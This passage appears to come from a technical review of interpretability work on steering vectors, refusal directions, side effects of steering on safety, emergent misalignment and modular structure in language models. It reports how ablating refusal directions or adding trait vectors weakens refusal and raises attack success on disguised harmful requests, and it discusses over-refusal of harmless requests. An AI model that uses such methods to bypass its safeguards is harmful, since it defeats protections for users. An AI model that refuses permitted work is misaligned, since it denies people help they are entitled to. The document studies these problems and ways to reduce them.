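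Whole-state patching can also understate what the network does at a place if the information is spread over several tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured how much each place adds when copied together with one other region of the sentence. DAS still exceeded this stronger reference at nearly 16,000 places, but the reference would miss an effect that needs three or more regions together.

### How far this reaches refusal directions

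Like cross-entropy DAS, RDO keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target text, through its addition and ablation terms. But RDO adds and ablates directions instead of interchanging them, and Tanyel and Ayvaz say that their numbers do not apply to those uses. The argument below is an inference from the first-order arithmetic.

Ablation is the closer of the two because it is equivalent to an interchange with an activation whose component along r is 0. Its effect is −(wᵀr)(rᵀx), again the product of how strongly the output responds to r and how much of r the activation contains. A search that maximises this effect should also prefer a direction that compromises between these two factors, and so includes some of a direction that the activations barely contain.

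Adding αr has the effect αwᵀr, which depends only on the gradient w. The best direction to add is therefore w, even if the two sets of inputs barely differ along it. At equal length, adding w has 1/cos θ times the effect of adding the mean difference, or 1.41 times in the two-number example above.

The refusal results show little sign of such inflation. On average, ablating the RDO direction and ablating the DIM direction had effects within one percentage point of each other. RDO's target texts came from the DIM intervention, its penalty discourages changes on harmless requests, and its cross-entropy loss falls little further once the target text is probable, all of which should limit inflation. The two directions could still reach similar success rates in different ways.

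Gradient search clearly beat DIM on most AxBench concepts and in Qwen3 8B. The inference matters more in such cases, because part of the lead could be inflation of this kind.

### Activations that ordinary text never produces

All of these problems involve edits that put the model in a state it would not otherwise reach. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that this is common in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They found that interchanges, mean-difference edits and sparse autoencoder reconstructions all shifted real activations away from their natural distribution. An interchange can do this even when it combines two natural activations. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at a distance of 1.41 from the centre.

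Grant and colleagues call the shift harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not. Which label applies depends on what the intervention is meant to show. An edit that produces the right answer through an unusual pathway is fine as a way to control the model but misleading as an account of how the model works.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built pernicious cases by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5 7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had relied on them. When the models chose between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successful interventions got most of their effect from a planted pathway, except with the pathways designed to be hardest to detect. DAS therefore readily relies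 on such pathways when they exist.

On the same task, measuring the distance from the edited activation to the nearest natural one was worse than guessing at detecting these cases, because successes through the hidden pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations. Forcing later neurons back into their usual range and checking whether the effect disappeared worked better, but this test became unreliable when every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was unusual.

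Planted pathways may be easier to exploit than anything in a real model. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on neurons outside their usual range. The figure was about 30% in unmodified Qwen2.5 7B for one kind of search, which they had barred from using the directions that carry the real signal.

These low figures are compatible with the inflation that Tanyel and Ayvaz found almost everywhere, because the two studies measured different things. Liu and Chen looked for MLP neurons with unusual values at the last token. Much of the inflation ran through attention, and an interchange along one direction never changes the activation more than copying the whole activation would. An effect can therefore be inflated while every neuron stays within its normal range.

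More flexible searches make the problem worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a search that may transform activations in any nonlinear way before the interchange can match any network to any algorithm. In experiments, they reached 100% accuracy on the task of completing sentences with the right name, using language models with random weights. The proof does not apply to single directions, which are linear, but the random MLP in GPT-2 shows that a linear search can also find a working direction where the model has learned nothing.

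### Checks for a direction that works

If the goal is only to control a model, measuring the change in behaviour and the side effects is enough. Claiming that the search has found a direction the model uses requires more evidence, most of which takes little computation to gather compared with the search.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a three-step check. The researcher measures the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place, both alone and together with one other region, and reports the learned direction's effect as a multiple of the whole activation's effect. They attribute any excess over the whole activation's effect to the search objective. If copying the whole activation has no effect, an effect from the learned direction is not evidence that the model uses that place. The check needs at most five forward passes for each pair of inputs, including one with attention frozen.

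For refusal, an analogous baseline would swap whole activations between closely matched harmful and harmless requests, at the layer where the search found its direction. If the swap barely changes refusal but ablating the learned direction stops it, the ablation probably works through a mechanism the model does not normally use. The swap has to cover the same tokens and layers as the ablation, because RDO ablates its direction throughout the model.

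The other experiments suggest several more things to report:

- the behaviour without any steering, and the length of the steering vector compared with that of any perturbation;
- how much ordinary activations vary along the direction, and how much of the effect remains after removing the part along which they hardly vary;
- the result of the same search on a model with random weights;
- the effect on new inputs of directions from several starting points;
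- whether the effect survives when later neurons must stay within their usual range.

A direction can fail the second check and still be genuine, as Cai and colleagues' reasoning vectors probably were. The researcher then needs an independent measure of how the model changes when it does the task without intervention.

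## Side effects on other behaviours

A direction that reliably controls one behaviour may also change others. Tests of general ability often find few side effects, but tests of closely related behaviours usually find more.

### What tests of general ability miss

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call an intervention specific if it changes only the intended property. They divide specificity into three parts:

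- general specificity, which means that fluency and performance on unrelated tasks stay the same;
- control specificity, which means that closely related behaviours stay the same;
- robust specificity, which means that those related behaviours also stay the same on unusual inputs, such as harmful requests disguised to get past a refusal.

Their test case is over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about making a prop knife for a play. They steered four models to answer these requests while still refusing harmful ones. The table gives the percentage results for difference in means (DIM) before and after steering. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the safety scores come from the judge model Llama Guard 2.

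| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

All five steering methods reduced safety on disguised harmful requests in all four models, by 5 to 30 percentage points. Most changes on MMLU and on plain harmful requests were not statistically significant.

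An edit can have this pattern of effects if refusal depends on a threshold. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component along some direction is above 4, and the component is 0 for an arithmetic question, 9 for a plain harmful request and 5 for a disguised one. Steering that subtracts 2 changes these to −2, 7 and 3, so the model stops refusing the disguised request but still refuses the plain one and answers the arithmetic question. Testing more arithmetic questions would not reveal the problem, because they are all far from the threshold. Goyal and Daumé found some support for this kind of explanation in the models' activations. Disguised harmful requests lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did, at least in the two principal components they plotted.

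Steps meant to protect refusal did not prevent the loss. Goyal and Daumé added examples of correct refusals to the training data, but the results were similar without them. One method makes the direction for mistaken refusals orthogonal to the direction for correct ones, but safety on disguised requests still fell by 9 to 25 points. Training a vector only to make the desired answers more probable was riskier for general ability, and it lowered Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score by 29 points, from 62.

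A limit on KL divergence can miss side effects in the same way if the researcher measures it only on ordinary requests. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared five contrastive steering methods on 18 datasets in *SteeringSafety*. By default, they discarded any setting that changed next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. All five methods still had substantial side effects. Suppressing refusal often lowered scores on commonsense moral judgment. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25 points to the right in one case and 28 points to the left in another.

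### Unrelated traits and refusal

Li and colleagues audited vectors for nine traits, including openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, none of which were chosen for a connection with refusal. They added each vector to six chat models and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful requests, both plain and combined with two simple attacks. Depending on the trait, steering raised the ASR by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. On plain requests, the changes were typically below 15 points.

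A vector's cosine similarity to the DIM refusal direction predicted its effect on ASR well. Under one of the attacks, the correlation between this similarity and the change in ASR was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, so vectors pointing away from refusal made attacks more successful. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, the correlation was 0.15, although this model followed the general pattern in the other two conditions. Each correlation comes from only nine vectors.

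A vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts the side effect but accounts for only a small part of it. Li and colleagues removed the overlapping component from each vector before adding it. If that component caused the whole side effect, the attack success rate (ASR) should have returned to normal, but the average change in ASR typically shrank by only 15–25%. They suggest that the vectors also overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers recreate the component. Either explanation could be true if vectors that point away from the difference-in-means (DIM) direction also tend to weaken refusal in other ways.

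The audit also reports that steering left general ability nearly unchanged, but its evidence is weak. Qwen2.5 7B scored 46.1 on MMLU without steering, and between 42.9 and 58.4 with the self-awareness vector subtracted or added. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, each of the four Qwen models had the same score to one decimal place under every vector. This is so unlikely that the vectors may not have been active during the test. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) later reported changes of up to 9.5 points on TriviaQA in Qwen models.

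Vectors that control output format can have the same side effect on safety. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering a model to answer in JSON raised the success rate of one automated attack from 20% to 26%, and that steering it to comply with harmless requests raised the rate to 34%.

### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects much more broadly. They defined 67 behaviours, from conciseness to detecting harmful intent, and computed DIM vectors for them in three models. They steered with each vector that reliably changed the behaviour it was computed for, about 50 per model, and had a judge model score every response on all 67 behaviours.

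Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. The side effects were far from independent. A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of their variance, and their participation ratio was below 5. Overlapping behaviour definitions do not fully explain this, because the largest pattern in unsteered text explained only about 10% of the variance in scores.

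Many side effects were asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity cannot predict such cases because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation.

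Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by estimating what later layers do to a steering vector. From ordinary text, they fitted a linear map W from activations at the steering layer to activations a few layers later, and a linear probe p for each behaviour. The predicted side effect of a vector v is then

pᵀWv

For the strongest predicted effects, the forecast gave the right sign in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecast can change when the two behaviours are swapped, because v describes how to induce one behaviour and p describes how to recognise the other.

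Unlike the audit, they found that similarity to the refusal direction did not predict how much a vector changed refusal. This may be because the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues counted successful attacks on harmful requests. Ong and colleagues scored refusal across six sets of prompts, only one of which contained borderline-harmful requests, so many of their responses were probably far from any refusal threshold. Whatever the explanation, low similarity is poor evidence that a vector is safe.

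### Removing a component that weakens safety

Li and Kasneci tried to remove the side effect on safety by gradient search. Their method, CAST, removes the component of a contrastive steering vector v along a learned direction r, then rescales the result to the original length. The search chooses r using three measures:

- Safety is the objective. On harmful requests, the search rewards keeping words typical of refusals at least as probable as they are without steering.
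- The effect constraint limits the KL divergence between outputs with the new vector and with the original one, on prompts about the intended trait.
- The false-refusal constraint stops those same words from becoming more probable on harmless requests that sound harmful.

The weight on each constraint rises while the vector violates it and falls once the vector satisfies it. Li and Kasneci tested the constraints' effect by leaving them out when steering Llama 3.1 8B towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The table gives changes from the unsteered model, with the intended effect on a scale from 0 to 10 and the other columns in percentage points.

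| Vector | ASR | Intended effect | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Both constraints | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No false-refusal constraint | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| No effect constraint | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither constraint | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without constraints, the search made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests. With both, it removed most of the side effect on safety and kept the intended one. The results were similar across three models and three traits. These are the average ASRs over seven conditions, six of them attacks:

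| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| CAST | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The method also worked against three types of attack not used in the search. Li and Kasneci report that no condition stayed more than 5 points above the unsteered ASR, but this holds only for averages over the three traits. In the worst single case, the original vector raised the ASR by 47.2 points and the new one by 12.5.

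They conclude that the harm comes from a separable component of the vector v. Another explanation is possible, because removing a single direction r and restoring the original length can turn v into any vector of the same length less than 90° away from it. For example, if v = (1, 0) and r = (0.71, −0.71), removing r gives (0.5, 0.5), which becomes (0.71, 0.71) after rescaling. The second number was zero in v and is now positive. If a positive second number promotes refusal, the search has reduced the harm by adding a protective component rather than by removing a harmful one.

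Removing a harmful component should return the attack success rate (ASR) to the unsteered level, but in both Qwen models the average ASR fell below it, which suggests that steering sometimes does more than remove the component. The safety objective rewards this, since it keeps improving as refusals become more probable than in the unsteered model.

Li and Kasneci also tried removing subspaces of two, four and eight dimensions and found no consistent benefit. This comparison cannot show that the harmful component is one-dimensional, because the part of v in any subspace is a single vector, and removing that vector's direction alone gives the same result. Any difference between the versions must come from the search.

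There is better evidence that different vectors weaken safety in related ways. The directions that CAST removed for different traits had cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84, well above what would be expected of random directions in thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged the directions for three traits and removed the result from a sycophancy vector they had left out of the search. This reduced the vector's effect on the average ASR from +10.6 to +4.7 points. A search run on that vector alone brought the effect down to −5.5, so the shared part accounts for only some of the improvement. The original sycophancy vector had barely changed sycophancy (+0.05 on the 10-point scale), which shows that a vector can have a large side effect even when its intended effect is small.

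### Matching reference activations

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, optimise a replacement vector directly. They compare activations at a later layer instead of output probabilities. If z(x, v) is the last token's activation there when the model reads x with v added, the loss is

L(v) = ‖z(a, v) − z(a, v₀)‖² + λ‖z(b, v) − z(b, 0)‖²

v₀ is the original steering vector, a is a prompt where its effect is wanted, and b is a harmful request. The first term keeps the effect of v₀ on prompts like a. The second makes the model process harmful requests as if there were no steering, and λ sets the balance between the two. After each step, the method rescales v to the length of v₀ so that the search cannot reduce side effects just by shrinking v. The search can still weaken the steering by turning v towards directions that have little effect.

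In Qwen2.5 7B, steering towards corrigibility raised the attack success rate from 28.7% to 45.0%. With the replacement vector, the rate was between 26.6% and 34.1%, depending on which later layer the loss used. The replacement vector therefore removed most of the side effect, but only some settings brought the rate below the unsteered level.

Aravindan and colleagues also reversed the two roles to make a refusal vector more selective. The loss then matched the refusal-steered model on harmful requests and the unsteered model on harmless ones:

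| Model and vector | ASR | Harmless requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 32.5 | 56.3 |
| Refusal vector | 14.1 | 38.4 |
| OPIUM | 27.5 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 25.3 | 43.7 |
| Refusal vector | 15.3 | 39.0 |
| OPIUM | 20.3 | 41.0 |

In Llama, the new vector kept half of the safety gain and recovered a little under half of the lost answers. Adding the original vector at half strength might have done about as well, so it would be a useful control. The Qwen result is harder to explain as weaker steering, because the model answered more harmless requests than it did without steering, though it kept only about a quarter of the safety gain.

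The method can fail when the intended effect and the side effect overlap in meaning. Aravindan and colleagues give the example of steering a model to answer in another language. Its refusals of harmful requests should then be in that language too, but making it match the unsteered model on those requests would make it refuse in English.

### Separable effects or separate mechanisms?

With both methods, a vector can have one effect without another on the tested prompts. This can happen even if the two behaviours don't have separate mechanisms. A small vector v changes one behaviour by about gᵀv and the other by about hᵀv, where g and h are their gradients. Unless g and h point along the same line, some vector changes the first behaviour without changing the second.

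For example, suppose behaviour A depends on the sum of two numbers, so g = (1, 1), and behaviour B depends only on the first number, so h = (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) changes both behaviours by 1, while adding (0, 1) changes only A. A can therefore be changed without changing B, even though both rely on the first number and damage to whatever produces that number would impair both. With thousands of dimensions, a search can find a direction that changes one behaviour while leaving many others unchanged.

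The gradients differ from prompt to prompt, so success on new prompts is more informative than success on the training prompts. CAST transfers to unseen attacks, which suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses and makes it unlikely that the search only fitted its examples. OPIUM comes closer to testing the mechanism because it compares activations, but only at one layer and one token. The evidence would be stronger if steering with the new vector left activity along several known refusal directions unchanged at every layer, including on disguised requests.

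### Narrow and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviours that the training data don't cover. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code, also starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The training loss covers only the narrow task, so a change confined to that task and a general change in character could both fit the data. If training finds the general change more easily, a gradient-based search for directions may also tend to find directions with broad effects unless the loss penalises side effects.

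The change can be very simple. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause it. Such an adapter adds

b(aᵀx)

to the output of one weight matrix, where x is the matrix's input and training chooses a and b. It always writes along the direction b, by an amount that depends on the input, which makes it a close relative of a steering vector. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, used rank-1 adapters on nine layers of Qwen2.5 14B to make the phenomenon easier to study.

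Indirect evidence suggests that training favours the broad solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 learning schedules on one model and one narrow domain. No run fitted the training data at least as well while staying better aligned elsewhere. Fine-tuning also shifted activations similarly on training prompts and unrelated evaluation prompts. But changing the schedule only varies how training explores the possible solutions, so a narrow solution may exist that none of the runs reached. A more direct test is to penalise changes outside the domain and compare the resulting narrow solution with the broad one on training loss, size and stability.

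Emergent misalignment may also be less stable than it first appeared. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples appeared to reverse the misalignment almost at once, largely because of differences in response length. The paper also found only limited evidence of a consistent internal signature. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that the standard benchmark gives substantially different results when the test prompts are longer. Some of what looks like a broad change in the model may therefore reflect the format of the training data or the test.

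## Evidence of modules in the model's own activity

Researchers can also look for modules by comparing the directions, features or neurons that a model uses on different kinds of ordinary input. This does not require searching for an edit that changes the output, and the differences found come from the model's normal activity. Researchers still need to intervene on them to show that they affect what the model does.

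### Refusing for different reasons

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 sets of requests that a model should decline. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Two contain requests that the model cannot fulfil or that treat it as a human being, two contain incomplete or indeterminate requests, and one comes from a test for over-refusal. For each set, the researchers computed a difference-in-means (DIM) direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

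In Gemma, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. The lowest was −0.06, between over-refusal and incomplete requests, and the highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories. The directions also grouped by the reason for refusing rather than by the dataset that supplied the requests.

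The table shows Gemma's results for six of the sets. A judge model classified the reasons that Gemma gave when it refused harmful requests with each direction added. The last column comes from a separate experiment, which ablated a safety direction on requests that Gemma had always refused before.

| Set of requests | Harmless requests refused with the direction added | Most common reason given | Still refused with a safety direction ablated |
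|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as human | 97% | Inability (100%) | 45% |
| Needs an ability the model lacks | 97% | Inability (100%) | 45% |
| Incomplete | 94% | Unclear request (76%) | 34% |
| Indeterminate | 93% | Inability (92%) | 45% |
| General safety | 100% | Safety (100%) | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 100% | Safety (88%) | 0% |

Adding any of the directions made Gemma refuse nearly everything, but the reasons it gave depended on the direction. With the first direction added, for example, it answered a question about stealing by saying that it was an AI and could not steal. Llama's reasons depended less on the direction, and it most often cited safety even with the first direction added.

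Pushes this strong make the directions look more alike than they are, since no direction can raise the refusal rate above 100%. A weaker push in Llama, which avoids this ceiling, raised refusals of harmful requests from 44% to between 46% and 60%, depending on the direction, and refusals of harmless ones from 26% to between 30% and 34%. The effects were similar but not identical. The direction for incomplete requests was a clear exception in Qwen, where adding it did not raise the refusal rate at all.

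Ablating the safety direction stopped more than half of Gemma's refusals on the four non-safety sets, leaving 34–45%. This is a large effect given how little the directions overlap. Of the 11 directions, the one closest to Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction has a cosine similarity of at most 0.31 with the four non-safety directions, and a single ablation at that angle removes only about 10% of the component along a non-safety direction. Refusals for different reasons probably share something that cosine similarity does not measure. The other two models also kept refusing some non-safety requests (11–49%), but the researchers had selected the requests by whether Gemma refused them, so these figures do not measure how much ablation changed the other models' refusals.

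The amount of refusal left also depends on which examples the researchers used to compute the direction. Two directions computed from different selections of examples in the same safety dataset stopped 2% and 76% of Gemma's refusals on a mixed test set. On the same test, no single-category direction stopped more than 14%. A direction computed from a simple mixture of all 11 sets stopped an average of 46%, according to the paper's appendix. The main table lists 81% for this direction, which would be strong evidence of a shared component, but the appendix gives that figure for the best run of a more selective mixture.

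The researchers then used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for what the directions share. For each set, they ranked the 16,384 features of a Gemma SAE by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on answered ones. At one middle layer, all 11 sets shared 893 of their top 1,000 features. Other features ranked highly for only some sets and matched a style or topic, such as short expressions of confusion or legal disclaimers. Adding the average direction of a set's top ten features induced refusal, while random features had much weaker effects.

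The 893 figure may overstate the overlap. If fewer than 1,000 features are more active on refused requests, features with no difference in activity fill the rest of the list, and these could be the same in every list. Ten of the 11 sets also used the same pool of harmless requests for comparison, which could add to the overlap. A shared feature may not have a single meaning. A language model labelled one of them as a response to missing input when given examples from all the datasets, but as a response to requests about malware and doxxing when given only examples about crime.

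### Lack of knowledge and lack of permission

Differences in topic could explain part of the distance between the 11 directions. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* by writing requests in groups of four. Each group has one request the model could not know the answer to, such as one about an invented person, and a similar request that is unsafe to answer. The other two requests are closely matched controls, one for each, that the model should answer. They kept 213 groups that six models all handled as intended. The models were versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with and without extra training in both kinds of refusal.

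The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. Most pairs among the 11 sets were less similar, which suggests that differences in topic made those directions diverge, although choosing the layer with the highest similarity also raises the figure for refusal.

Son and colleagues split each direction into a part along the line halfway between the two and a part specific to one kind of refusal. The shared part had a length of 0.92–0.95 and the specific part a length of 0.32–0.39. These lengths add no new evidence, because they follow from the cosine similarity c:

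shared = √((1 + c)/2), specific = √((1 − c)/2)

Even two directions at right angles would have a shared part of 0.71 by this measure. The independent evidence comes from two probes: one for the shared refusal signal, which beat its chance level by about 0.45 in AUROC, and one for the type-specific signal, which beat its own by about 0.11.

A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy (chance is 50%). Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared component. Alternatively, the probe trained on knowledge refusals may have learned an easy cue that safety refusals lack, such as an unfamiliar name. Probes tested on the same kind of refusal they were trained on were more accurate for knowledge refusals (about 95%) than for safety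 refusals (82–86%), which fits this explanation.

The paper describes refusal as a process in which the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The shared direction at the final layer makes words such as "sorry" more probable and "sure" less probable. The difference between the two directions separates words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The signal specific to knowledge refusals grows sharply only in the last layers, though part of that growth may be because activations usually get longer in later layers. The gap between the two probes also appears early in the network, so the model may distinguish the two kinds of request well before it states a reason.

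Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the control requests. The effect was strong in the specially trained Llama and small in Gemma. Adding only the specific part shifted the stated reason towards uncertainty or safety. Son and colleagues illustrate this shift with a single matched pair, so the counts of stated reasons across the 11 sets are better evidence.

### Neurons for different kinds of thinking

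Everything above concerns one behaviour. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which rely on different networks in the human brain. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. Each task consists of pairs of inputs that differ in a detail that changes the answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16".

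For every neuron in the MLPs, they estimated its importance to a task as

(z − z′) × g

Here z and z′ are the neuron's activations on the two inputs, and g is the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer with respect to that activation. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the inputs and the model's preference is sensitive to that activation. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both lists by the number in at least one.

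The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. At those rates, two lists of 1,000 neurons each would share about 229 neurons within a domain and 58 across domains.

They then tested whether the neurons important for one task also mattered for others. While the model worked on a second task, they replaced those neurons' activations with the values they would have had on the other input of the pair. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

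| Source of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but the other three were. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average values gave smaller effects with the same pattern.

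The main concern is that tasks in the same domain might share neurons only because their prompts use similar words. Grouping the tasks by the similarity of their prompts recovered the four domains much less well than grouping them by shared neurons. Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on a small GPT-2 model that could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so the full pattern seems to depend on the model being able to do the tasks. Prompt format may still contribute, since seven of the nine physical tasks share one template.

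The domains are also far from fully separate. Two random lists of 0.1% of the neurons would overlap by about 0.05%, so the 3.0% overlap across domains is some 60 times what chance would give, presumably because some neurons affect almost any answer. The separation is strongest among the most important neurons and weakens as the lists grow. With the top 5% of neurons, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. In Qwen2.5 32B, ablating that many neurons lowered accuracy by 43 points within a domain and by 17 points in other domains.

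### Modules that single neurons hide

A network can keep two functions separate even if every neuron contributes to both. Suppose one function depends on the sum of two neurons' activations and the other on their difference. Changing only one neuron's activation affects both functions, but moving the activations along the direction (0.71, 0.71) changes only the sum, and moving them along (0.71, −0.71) changes only the difference.

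Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for this kind of structure in three ways. They sorted neurons into groups, rotated the activation space, and applied more general linear maps that can also stretch and skew it. Each map had to produce one group of coordinates sufficient for task A and another sufficient for task B. They then ablated each group and calculated a double dissociation index:

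index = smaller loss on the intended task − larger loss on the other task

Negative values count as 0. For example, if the two ablations lower accuracy on their intended tasks by 0.5 and 0.6, and on the other tasks by 0.1 and 0.05, the index is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The index is high only if both ablations are selective.

Skewed maps can help when the directions for two functions are not at right angles. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and s = (0, 1), the activation (3, 5) equals 5r + s. Ordinary ablation of r subtracts 5.8r, because s has a component of 0.8 along r. This leaves −0.8r + s. Ablation in the skewed coordinates subtracts exactly 5r and leaves s.

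Most of the evidence comes from small recurrent networks with 256 neurons. One network with the tanh activation function learned 11 tasks. For two unrelated tasks, the index was 0.00 when the researchers selected neurons by their activity, 0.08 with the best sorting of neurons, 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with a general linear map. In a network with a different activation function, selecting neurons alone gave 0.59. Whether modules line up with neurons can therefore depend on the activation function, which has little to do with the tasks.

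Controls run by Saha and colleagues make it unlikely that these maps, which were learned by gradient descent, created the separation themselves, as a flexible enough map might. In networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, learned maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with about 0.001 for random maps that stretched the space equally and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. For pairs of tasks that share part of their computation, the best index was only 0.05.

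Experiments on the same networks show why one direction may be too few. Regression found single directions that explained about 77% of the variance in the strength of the motion and colour signals. Ablating these directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while ablating the learned subspaces selectively impaired performance on the intended task.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, Saha and colleagues separated sentence structure and meaning into different subspaces, then checked whether each subspace placed a sentence near others with the same structure or the same meaning. In one model, the structure subspace's relative advantage at matching structure was 0.33 after sorting neurons, 0.85 after a rotation and 0.94 after a general linear map. The two kinds of information are therefore separable, but the study included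 no ablation to test whether the model uses them separately.

### Features that activate together

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped SAE features instead of neurons or subspaces. They ran Gemma 2 2B on short prompts, such as a question about China's capital, and recorded the most active features at each token. They linked features in neighbouring layers whose activity across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, and dropped features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text. They treated each remaining connected group as a candidate module.

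Some groups corresponded to a concept, such as China, and others to a relation, such as "capital city". Ablating the China group and amplifying the Nigeria group made the model answer as if the question had been about Nigeria. The researchers could also change the relation, or both at once. The table shows how often the model gave the expected new answer:

| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
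|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For facts about countries, using only each group's most influential feature gave 83%, 83% and 75%, so the groups captured more than their best single members. The country groups were also fairly specific. Ablating them left accuracy at 100% on questions about other country facts and on verbs, and at 93% on translation. The verb groups were less specific, and ablating them reduced accuracy to 63–73% on all three tasks.

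Deng and colleagues measured modularity by effects and specificity, but they grouped features by correlation, which is a weak criterion by itself. In a short prompt, any two features that are active only on the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they represent. A group may therefore start as little more than a list of features that respond to the same word. The researchers also chose among the groups by hand, partly based on the effects of ablating them. The better evidence for modularity is that the groups still worked when the questions were worded differently and that concepts and relations could be combined.

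### How these measures compare with optimised directions

The neuron study's importance score has the same two factors as the effect of an interchange, namely how much the activity varies and how sensitive the output is to it. Gradient search can inflate the interchange effect by mixing a direction that varies with one that the output is sensitive to. Ranking neurons one at a time cannot create such a mixture because it selects from existing neurons, but it misses modules spread across many neurons, like those in the tanh networks. Learned maps can find those modules, but they need the controls with random maps and shuffled answers.

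The measures also test different kinds of separation. Two directions can be representationally independent even if they control the same behaviour through a single mechanism. Double dissociation requires two behaviours, each of which can fail while the other stays intact.

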